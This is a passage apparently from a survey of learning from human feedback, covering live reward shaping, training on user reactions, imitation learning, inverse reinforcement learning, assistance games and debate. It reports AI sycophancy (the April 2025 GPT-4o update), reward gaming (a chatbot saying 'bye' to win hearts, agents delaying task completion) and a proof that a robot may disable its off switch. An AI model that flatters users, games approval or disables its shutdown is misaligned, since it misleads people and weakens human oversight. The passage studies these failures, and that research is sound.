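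MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a small wheeled robot that had a camera and chose an action every 33 milliseconds. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but failed to learn the two that the trainer had to build up from parts.

One test shows why. The team taught a TAMER robot to stay still near the ball by rewarding it many times in quick succession, and to drive forward when only a cylinder was in view. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. TAMER treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of the value of staying, so driving forward now had the higher estimated value. Under COACH, any approval makes an action more likely. However, the comparison is small, and its only trainer was one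 of COACH's inventors, who knew how to get the best results from it.

Researchers later added deep neural networks to both methods. Deep TAMER (2018), which was tested on the Atari game Bowling, learned from raw images. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to do the same. This version had to allow for a reaction time of just over a second, compared with 0.2 seconds for the wheeled robot, so the delay has to be set for each trainer and task.

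### Whether live feedback still costs too much

At the wage of about $7 an hour that Christiano's team assumed, the wheeled robot's two minutes of training would cost about 24 cents. The robot learned so fast partly because researchers had already written the visual features it needed, such as how much pink was in each part of the image. The 2017 agents needed so much practice because they had to learn such features from the screen. The objection therefore applied to live training from scratch. A pretrained language model already has rich internal features, so it ought to be closer to the robot than to the Atari player, though none of these experiments tests that.

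The second half of the objection was that trainers had to be paid. Users give feedback for free, but only occasionally. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used reactions to Meta's chatbot, whose users can press and hold a message to give it a heart. About one message in a thousand gets one. Their training data included 100,000 messages with hearts, which at that rate would take about 100 million messages to collect. Few organizations other than the largest companies could repeat this.

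Written feedback is much more plentiful. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify users' messages in the WildChat conversations. In 26.51% of messages the user tried again with some feedback on the last answer, and in only 1.25% the user expressed praise or satisfaction. Knox and Stone found the opposite, with trainers giving more approval than disapproval, although neither team compares the two results. The difference is probably because chatbot users aren't trying to teach anything, so they write back when they need a better answer and leave once they have what they came for.

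So the price of human time is a much weaker objection than it was in 2017. But a model in training still produces far more answers than anyone reacts to. Meta's team used a reward model to deal with this, as Christiano's team had.

### What happened when companies trained on reactions

Most of this recent work is not, strictly speaking, interactive shaping, because the model doesn't learn during the conversation. Developers collect reactions, train on them later and release a new version. As in TAMER, people signal approval or disapproval, but they never see how any one reaction changes the model.

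Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a chatbot, weighting these predictions at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. They tested each version on at least a million live prompts. Compared with the version weighted at 0, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts and the 0.3 version received 28% more, or about 280 extra hearts per million messages.

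The third version also wrote "bye" four times as often, in 2.8% of its responses, and sometimes repeated it turn after turn to a user who hadn't said goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get one. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Knox and Stone's agents had avoided finishing to keep collecting approval, while this one tried to end conversations early because approval often came at the end. Han and colleagues don't make that connection, but in both cases the agent learned when people give rewards but not why they give them.

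They write that helpfulness and safety were maintained alongside the gain of up to 28%, but by their own figures the helpfulness score fell by 4% in the middle version and by 16% in the third. The middle version looks like the better product.

Some of the trouble may come from how Meta's team handled missing feedback. TAMER learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback, but Meta's reward model counted every message without a heart as a negative example, even though nearly all messages go without one. The model sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals of harmful requests, which people rarely reward with a heart. Filtering the data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety score to correct the problem.

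Jin and colleagues, also at Meta, had a model revise each unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the revision. They also included summaries of each user's past conversations in the training, returning to the approach used in Cobot of learning each person's tastes separately. Training on feedback from simulated users, who pointed out faulty steps in solutions to math problems, raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. These gains depended on filtering out low-quality feedback and came from a fixed set of old conversations.

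Two methods published in March 2026 also learn from text. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model without a reward model, by comparing its original answer with the one it would have given had it already seen the user's reply. This training improved alignment and instruction-following on standard benchmarks without harming other abilities. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a loop in which a deployed model extracts lessons from its experience, trains on them and is redeployed.

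*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested whether such a loop keeps working over months, in 127 trials of up to a simulated year. Small language models did 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In a shopping task, a second model chose those attempts based on the reactions of simulated customers. One version of it mistook polite resignation ("thanks for trying") for success, and three of its five trials collapsed after the first night. A more careful version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict at all. In four of its five trials, the shopping models did nearly as well for two weeks as models trained on the true outcomes. But it accepted few attempts for training, and by day 60 the models in those four trials had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work.

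The worst result came from a customer-service task in which customers saw only the conversation and couldn't check whether the agent had done what it promised. The second model classified their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it chose for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. Classifying reactions more accurately can't fix this, because the customers didn't know the agent had failed. These customers were simulated, so it is uncertain how often real ones would do the same.

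### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

The best-known failure of training on reactions is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

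The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". But the update also included changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI says only that each "may have played a part". The buttons probably contributed, but we can't tell how much because OpenAI hasn't published a version of the model trained without the thumbs data.

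The reasons nobody stopped the release are better documented. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down among their measures, so if a model has learned to win thumbs-up by flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement. Meta's trial had the same weakness because it counted the hearts its model had learned to attract. The researchers found the stray goodbyes by reading the responses.

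OpenAI's first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI doesn't mention the older research, but its explanation bears on the assumption behind TAMER, which can safely ignore future consequences only if the trainer has already considered them. A person teaching an agent to play Tetris usually has, but someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit their job and gets an enthusiastic yes may press thumbs-up long before they know how it turns out.

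### What live correction could add to alignment

Training on stored reactions loses two useful features of the early systems. One is that a trainer could step in before a mistake was complete. A comparison comes only after the work is done, when an agent may have spent an hour on the wrong version of a task. Sophie's trainers tried to steer the robot's next action without being asked to, and the robot learned better once it could use that guidance. An agent on a long task could similarly use a remark made halfway through.

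The trainer's standard can also change. A reward model trained on last year's comparisons reflects last year's standards until someone collects new comparisons. Under COACH, a trainer can raise the standard at any time, and the agent adjusts. For the same reason, old reactions probably become less reliable. If people judge an answer against what they have come to expect, a thumbs-up from January may mean only that the answer was better than the January model's usual answers. Training on several years of stored ratings would then mix judgments made against different baselines. This is an inference from an experiment with a virtual dog, but a company with dated feedback from successive models could test it quickly.

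A moving standard also has a drawback, because the agent has no fixed goal to fall back on. If a trainer praises a half-right action as a step in the right direction and then leaves, the agent has learned to repeat that action rather than improve on it.

Whose approval counts also matters. Pooling reactions gives the most weight to the people who react most, which in LambdaMOO would have led to many roll calls. Separate models for each user avoid this, but they could make flattery worse because each model would learn from only one person's approval.

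The most serious risk is that people approve of work they can't check, as in Kongsilp's customer-service task. Live approval should be safest where the person can see the result at once, as with a robot crossing a room or a paragraph whose tone is wrong. For medical advice or a promised refund, a developer could ask again a week later. Far fewer people would answer, but those who did would know what had happened.

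## Demonstrations: learning goals from examples of behaviour

People who give demonstrations show an agent what to do before it acts, instead of waiting to approve what it does. The agent can copy the behaviour, which researchers call behaviour cloning, or infer what the person was trying to achieve and find its own way of doing it. Suppose a person carrying coffee to a desk walks around a chair. A robot that copies the path will make the same detour even after someone moves the chair, while a robot that has inferred the goal will walk straight to the desk. A robot that infers goals could also get the goal wrong, for instance by concluding that the person likes to walk past the window.

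Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behaviour cloning. The main weakness of behaviour cloning appears in long tasks, and it is easy to overlook because the method worked well in InstructGPT's first stage and in LIMA.

### Why copying errors compound

A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so a system trained on that driver's steering sees few examples of how to get back from the verge. If it drifts there, it will probably make another mistake.

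*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper limit on the expected number of mistakes made by a system that copies an expert. If the system makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters, and the task has T steps, the limit is T² × ε. At an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, this is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so the limit doesn't rule out a mistake at every step. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be 100 × 0.01 = 1.

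The figure of 100 is an upper limit. In a simple bad case, a copy that makes one mistake gets every later step wrong. The chance of a mistake by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, and adding this up over 100 steps gives about 37 mistakes. Over 10 steps it gives about 0.5, so a task ten times as long has about 70 times as many mistakes.

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "Dataset Aggregation"), changes who is in control while the data is collected. In the first round, the expert performs the task and the learner trains on the result. In the next round, the learner performs it, and the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains on all the data so far, and the process repeats. The data now includes situations on the verge and the right way to leave it. In early rounds the expert can also take over some of the steps, because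 a poor learner would otherwise spend time in situations that a better one would never reach.

With enough rounds, the limit on extra mistakes becomes roughly u × T × ε, plus a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task. ε is the error rate in the situations the learner itself encounters, and u is the most extra mistakes that one wrong action can lead to if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover at once, u is 1, and the same 1% over 100 steps gives about 1 mistake. On a cliff road, where one wrong turn ends the journey, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

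It also needs an expert on call throughout training, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, question whether that is always worthwhile. They studied copying with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models, which penalizes a learner by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. They proved that if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the length of the task, not to its square. The older limit takes the error rate as given, but longer demonstrations contain more examples, and a learner trained with this loss can use them to make fewer mistakes per step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies relatively worse.

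The proof assumes that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. That is doubtful when a small model copies a large one, or when any model copies a person. Foster and colleagues found that the growth with the square of the length can be unavoidable when the expert's actions vary. The case for DAgger is therefore strongest when the learner is much weaker than its teacher, and language model developers now use it in that situation.

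### DAgger's return in language models

Distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student usually learns from text written by the teacher or a person, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) instead had the student write its own answers, then trained it to match the probabilities the teacher gave to each next piece of text. On average, students improved 2.1 times as much as with standard distillation on summarization, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic.

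Agarwal and colleagues write that they "draw heavily from imitation learning" and credit Ross's team with the idea of labelling the learner's own output. The AI company Thinking Machines writes in *On-Policy Distillation* that its version "draws inspiration from DAGGER". According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), NVIDIA used this method to train its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with more than ten specialized teachers, and the developers of Qwen3 reported that it gave better results than reinforcement learning in about a tenth of the computing time.

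Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, returned to something closer to the original. Their student and teacher shared the turns within a software repair task, with the student gradually taking more of them, and the teacher supplied the action it would have chosen at every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software bugs, their students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks, which was 3.9 and 3.6 points higher than with on-policy distillation, the next best method. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the smaller student led by a single task. The method needs only the teacher's actions, so the teacher can be a commercial model that doesn't reveal its probabilities. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a similar scheme, in which the student starts a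 task and an expert model finishes it.

Feedback on a student's own work does not always help. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which a reasoning model acts as its own teacher after seeing the solution to a problem. Across five models, this lowered accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 17% in relative terms.

In all this work the expert is another model, which can label every word of thousands of answers. Few people could do that, however much they were paid. DAgger seems to have returned because a cheap expert became available. The researchers who revived it knew and cited the 2010 paper, so histories centred on ChatGPT had not caused them to overlook it. But a student that copies a teacher also copies whatever goals the teacher has, so distillation can't show us how a model should learn goals from people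 in the first place.

### Inferring the goal behind behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented the first algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the behaviour was optimal.

Researchers faced the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, every action is optimal, so a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration. Doubling every reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A harder problem is that reward functions can match on everything the person did but differ on situations that never came up. Someone who walks to work along the river may like the water, the quiet or the bakery on the way, and we can't tell which until one of these changes.

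Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrated behaviour. Roughly, they preferred a reward under which that behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the rule is only a convenient way to choose and does not guarantee that the chosen reward is the true one.

The maximum-entropy form, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, drops the assumption of perfect behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the demonstrator in this form as "noisily expert", someone who usually does what is best but sometimes doesn't. In the simplest case, the formula for reward-rational choice, with β set to 1, gives the probability of each possible course of action. The form gets its name because this distribution has the highest entropy of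 all those that match the demonstrations on average in chosen respects, such as distance walked, meaning that it assumes the least about everything else.

Suppose the walker can take the river route or the main road, and takes the river route on nine days out of ten. If both routes have the same reward, each has a probability of 50%, and the chance of that exact sequence of choices is about 0.001. If the river route's reward is 2.2 higher, its probability is 90% and the chance of the sequence is about 0.039, roughly 40 times as high. The zero reward is therefore no longer a perfect explanation. But we still don't know why the walker prefers the river, or whether they like it a lot or like it a little and choose carefully.

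*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* includes a proof that comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity of this kind than demonstrations do. A demonstration shows only that one course of action beats others with the same starting point, whereas a comparison can rank any two. The proof concerns what each kind of feedback could reveal in total, without errors or limits on time. It is therefore consistent with the rug example, where a single demonstration gave the robot more information than a single comparison. A person with only an hour to give feedback might still teach a system more by demonstrating.

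Inferring a goal is harder than copying behaviour, but its advantage in new situations could justify the difficulty. Zeng and colleagues describe both methods as making the demonstrations as probable as possible, except that inverse reinforcement learning also requires the policy to be the best one for some reward function. They write that copying generally copes less well with new situations. One reason they give is that its errors grow with the square of the task's length, though Foster and colleagues have since shown that this can be avoided in some cases. Their other reason, which still applies, is that a system with a learned reward can depart from the demonstrations when circumstances change and still do what the person wanted.

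For years, though, the method failed on hard problems. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) reports that the leading methods failed on Atari games in a 2018 test, even with nearly optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. Christiano's team had already trained agents on Atari games from comparisons in 2017, so someone choosing a method in 2018 had a good technical reason to prefer comparisons.

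### When the machine knows that it doesn't know the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in having a robot watch people, infer their goals and adopt them. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that sees people wanting coffee every morning would want coffee for itself, when it should fetch coffee for them. The second is that people who know they are being watched have reason to behave differently. For example, making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it, because a good teacher would also point out where the spare beans are.

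Their alternative is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called the assistance game. The human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot scores better if it finds out what the human wants, so it doesn't need separate instructions to learn or ask questions. The human also scores better by teaching it.

In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. An expert acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips will infer that the human strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, the robot can infer that the human is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each,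 worth 50. The human loses 0.04 in the demonstration but gains 3.2 from what the robot makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that expert behaviour is not, in general, the best demonstration, so systems that assume people demonstrate by acting as experts will misread a person who is trying to teach.

The same team applied this reasoning to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a human who knows which case applies will stop the harmful action and allow the good one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot defers because it can learn something about the goal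 from the human's decision.

The result depends on the robot being uncertain and the human being competent. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting. If the human makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time in either case, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better by acting once the human is wrong more than 40% of the time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that even with a perfectly rational human, the robot can have reason to disable its switch when each sees only part of the situation. For example, the robot may have checked that an action is safe when the human hasn't, and expect the human to stop it by mistake, but a robot that was wrong about the action's safety could reason the same way.

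Assistance games are also very hard to solve, because the robot has to plan over everything the human might want and everything it might learn later. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation needed by an exponential factor and allowed for humans who are not fully rational. Even so, tests before 2025 used at most about ten possible goals, in small grids where the human might want lemons or gemstones.

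### What RLHF kept from learning by demonstration

An Atari experiment shows how demonstrations became a first step before learning from comparisons. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) thought that comparisons alone convey too little information, only a few hundred bits per hour, and that an agent that starts by acting at random may never do anything worth comparing. Their agent therefore began by imitating an expert's play, then improved with a reward model trained on comparisons of short clips. InstructGPT's developers, who cite this work, later trained their model in the same order.

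Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in most of the nine games tested. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore for a long time before it scores, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Enduro, the expert played rather badly, and the demonstrations hurt the agent's performance. Most of the comparisons came from a program that knew the true score, though the team also ran some tests with people.

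In one version, Ibarz and colleagues also used the demonstrations to train the reward model by automatically treating each expert clip as better than a clip of the agent's early play. They describe this as closely related to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's reward model learned only from rankings. The standard account retained copying demonstrations as a first stage but dropped inferring goals from them. It also dropped interaction, in which a system asks about the goal or learns it while working with someone.

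Tests on simulated robots suggest that goal inference can work about as well as comparisons. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used ten environments to train reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good kinds of situation are, and comparisons between such descriptions. Across the environments, other types of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons. Descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations came first in a swimming task.

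The rewards learned from demonstrations agreed poorly with the true reward, yet agents trained on them could do very well, nearly matching the expert at controlling a humanoid body. So a reward can be wrong in detail and still lead to good behaviour in the situations tested, though it might lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than descriptions or demonstrations did.

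Their experiment used 10,000 examples of each type, without adjusting for the work needed to produce them. The demonstrations came from expert programs, so producing them took almost no work. A person can compare two short clips in a few seconds, but may need minutes to demonstrate a movement. Even so, the results weaken the assumption that comparisons are inherently better.

### Goal inference in language models

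Language models are a better setting for these methods than Atari was, because a model can already write a reasonable answer before anyone infers a goal. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell expert answers from the model's own, using eight features such as helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. They used the classifier's score as the reward. As the model's answers came to resemble the expert's, they retrained the classifier so that it could still detect the remaining differences.

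They tested the method, PARED, on a model with 3 billion parameters, using 4,000 demonstrations written for either adults or children. The percentages below show how often another language model preferred each version to the original, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
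| Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

Goal inference worked best as an addition to copying when there were plenty of demonstrations, and did better than copying even by itself when there were few. The demonstrations evidently held information that supervised fine-tuning had not used. When the team instead maximized the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after fine-tuning, the result was only 73.8%, so learning what the expert's answers were like mattered more than scoring highly on those two features.

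GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in this test, although the paper's title mentions imitating humans, and another model scored their helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of the goal that PARED recovered may therefore have come from earlier preference training. The team didn't compare PARED with RLHF on fresh human judgements.

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) did use people. Its method, DITTO, learns a person's taste from a handful of examples by treating each one as better than anything the model writes. Each example therefore produces many comparisons to train on, much like the automatic labels that Ibarz and colleagues had used. In a user study on writing emails, participants got better results by showing the model what they wanted than by describing it. DITTO's outputs won 68.8% of their comparisons with those of other methods, compared with 55.5% for supervised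 fine-tuning and 46.9% for prompts that the participants wrote and revised themselves.

Both methods bring back goal inference as a way to produce a reward or comparisons for the existing training software. That makes it easy to adopt, but it leaves out the interaction that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning was meant to add.

### Assistance games at a larger scale

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistance game with more than 10^400 possible goals. In a version of the video game Minecraft, a human builds a house from a plan, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each incorrect change.

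PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, did badly at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues suspected that learning both what the human wanted and how to help from the same noisy score was too hard. Their system, AssistanceZero, separates the two tasks. A neural network predicts the human's plan and next actions, and a search procedure like those in chess programs uses these predictions to test possible moves.

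The assistant also needs a realistic simulated human to train with. Simulated humans that played optimally built much faster than real people. Those that copied recorded play built too slowly because their errors compounded, which is the problem DAgger was designed to fix. Combining copying with planning came closest to real players. With this simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26% of each house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning built about 3% and cut the human's actions by four.

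Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to supervised fine-tuning, which had only nine recorded sessions of a human assistant to imitate, after pretraining on 10,000 simulated games. AssistanceZero could practise with simulated humans and be scored against the true plan. The comparison also lacked an RLHF version, although Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF. They explain that a rater could hardly judge single actions, such as whether the assistant should have moved left or up. But raters could have compared longer clips, as they did for Christiano's team in 2017.

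*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language. It introduced REVOIR, which helps a language model decide whether to ask a question or act. The model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then considers possible answers to a question, estimates how much better it could do with each one, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble to the user. This calculation is similar to the robot's when it decides whether to wait at the off switch.

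In a test on household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than a model that always asked. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often acted without asking. The users were simulated, so we can only guess how much the questions would annoy real people.

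Ordinary models don't seem to learn from their usual training when to ask questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on ambiguous instructions for placing pieces and found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to show that they were asking at the right moments. REVOIR needs no extra training, so a developer could add it to a model trained with RLHF.

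### Christiano's objection

In a discussion of RLHF's effects, Paul Christiano wrote that a lot of older alignment work addresses parts of what RLHF already solves, but not the important ways in which RLHF fails. He thought much of it would be necessary only if RLHF needed an impossible amount of human data. When a reader asked for examples, he named inverse reinforcement learning and similar techniques. These learn from indirect evidence about what people value, so in many cases their main benefit is that they need less data. He thought their conclusions about people's preferences were "predictably worse than in RLHF". He allowed that inverse reinforcement learning might have a real chance of overcoming RLHF's limits, but thought most researchers weren't careful about what should be the central issue.

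Demonstrations don't obviously help with the main failure he had in mind, where people can't judge the consequences of what a system does. Someone who can't tell whether a program is secure probably can't write a secure one either, and inferring goals from that person's code would add uncertainty about which parts were mistakes.

Much of the evidence supports him. Ibarz and colleagues mainly showed that demonstrations save human time. PARED's advantage over copying without a warm-up appeared only when demonstrations were scarce, and DITTO is useful because a person needs to write only a few examples. These savings matter when the person is a busy surgeon or a model has to learn one user's taste, but they don't make anyone better at judging difficult work. The proof that comparisons can leave less ambiguity than demonstrations also fits his claim about the quality of the inferences.

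The best reply is that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, changes the system's goal as well as the evidence it learns from. This matters because RLHF has two failures that more data wouldn't fix. First, a model that fools the rater earns a high reward. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it would gain nothing by doing so in an assistance game, because its reward depends on what the person really wanted. Second, RLHF usually rewards single answers, which gives a model little reason to stay uncertain and ask questions, while an assistance game rewards the result of the whole interaction.

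The results support this reply's claim about interaction. AssistanceZero's use of corrections and REVOIR's well-chosen questions improve behaviour, beyond any saving in data. The claim about deception is still only theoretical. In Minecraft, a program knew the plan and scored every block, so nobody could be fooled about the result. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose that another model judge the outcome from a description of the user's task. That judge could also be fooled, which would bring back the problem the assistance game was supposed to remove.

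Christiano's objection is therefore right about most work that infers goals from demonstrations, but too broad if it also covers assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a setting that could test the rest of the reply. A coding assistant would work with a simulated user who sees only some of the tests its program must pass, but its reward would depend on the hidden tests too. An RLHF assistant could train on the same user's judgements. If the RLHF assistant learned to hide bugs and the first assistant learned to look for them, assistance games would have an advantage where Christiano thinks it matters most. The hidden tests would also have to miss some bugs, because outside a simulation nobody has a complete list of what the user wants.

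## Critique: feedback given as reasons and corrections

Critique can help people judge work they don't fully understand, which comparisons don't do. A person who can't judge a program's security unaided may still recognize a security hole once somebody points to the line that causes it. More simply, critique can give a system more information about what to change than a choice between outputs does.

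### How much a comparison leaves out

A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. If a reward model correctly gives one answer a 73% chance of winning, the person's choice carries about 0.84 bits on average. At 95% it carries about 0.29, because the result is rarely a surprise. If a reviewer instead reads one answer of 20 sentences and reports which sentence is wrong and which of five kinds of mistake it contains, there are 100 possible reports, so a report carries up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

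A ranking carries more information than a single choice. InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers at a time, and nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so one ranking can carry up to about 18.5 bits. But it doesn't include the contractor's reasons. If the preferred summary is both shorter and more accurate, the reward model can learn which quality mattered only from other examples.

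These figures are upper limits, because a critique may be mistaken or trivial, and it's useless to a system that can't understand it. A system can learn from a choice without knowing any language, but a critique such as "the summary leaves out the date" helps only if the system can find the date and add it. For a long time, the main obstacle to learning from critiques was that systems couldn't understand and act on them.

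### From written advice to debate

In the 1990s, people got around the obstacle by writing in a language the machine could already use. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) had an observer watch an agent learn by trial and error and occasionally make suggestions in a simple programming language. Their system inserted each suggestion into the neural network the agent used to estimate the value of its actions, and further practice refined the advice. Good advice significantly increased the agent's reward at any stage of training, and later advice brought further gains.

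Such advice and critique both give an agent more than a score, though advice tells it what to do and a critique usually concerns something it has already done. The drawback of such advice was that the adviser had to write code. Researchers kept working on this problem, and *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) surveys ways for agents to interpret advice that has no predefined meaning. Learning from spoken-style corrections such as "move a bit to the left" is now well studied in robotics.

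In 2018, people who had worked on the 2017 paper proposed a different use for critique: helping people judge an agent's work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a version called recursive reward modeling. People first train an agent on a simple task by judging its results. That agent then helps them judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third, and so on.

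Leike and colleagues gave the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take a person too long, so other agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train agents to do them in the ordinary way. The plan assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would accumulate from one agent to the next. If each step preserved 95% of the reliability of the one before, only about 60% would remain after ten steps.

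In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the agents criticize each other. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. If the question is where to go on holiday, for example, one agent might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The person may not have thought of either point, but each agent has a reason to raise whatever helps its case.

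A short debate can settle a large question because the agents pursue only the point on which they disagree. Suppose one agent states how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). The judge can't test every number in that range, so the agent gives a count for each half, and its opponent picks a half where the count is wrong. They divide that half again, and after 20 divisions a single number remains, which the judge can test.

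Irving and colleagues used this kind of argument to prove that, with perfect players, debate lets a judge with limited computing time answer any question in PSPACE. This is a class of very hard problems that includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. For real people and models, the method depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their only test was small and used neither human judges nor words. A program that saw six pixels of each handwritten digit identified 59.4% of the digits correctly, and 88.9% when two debating agents chose the pixels.

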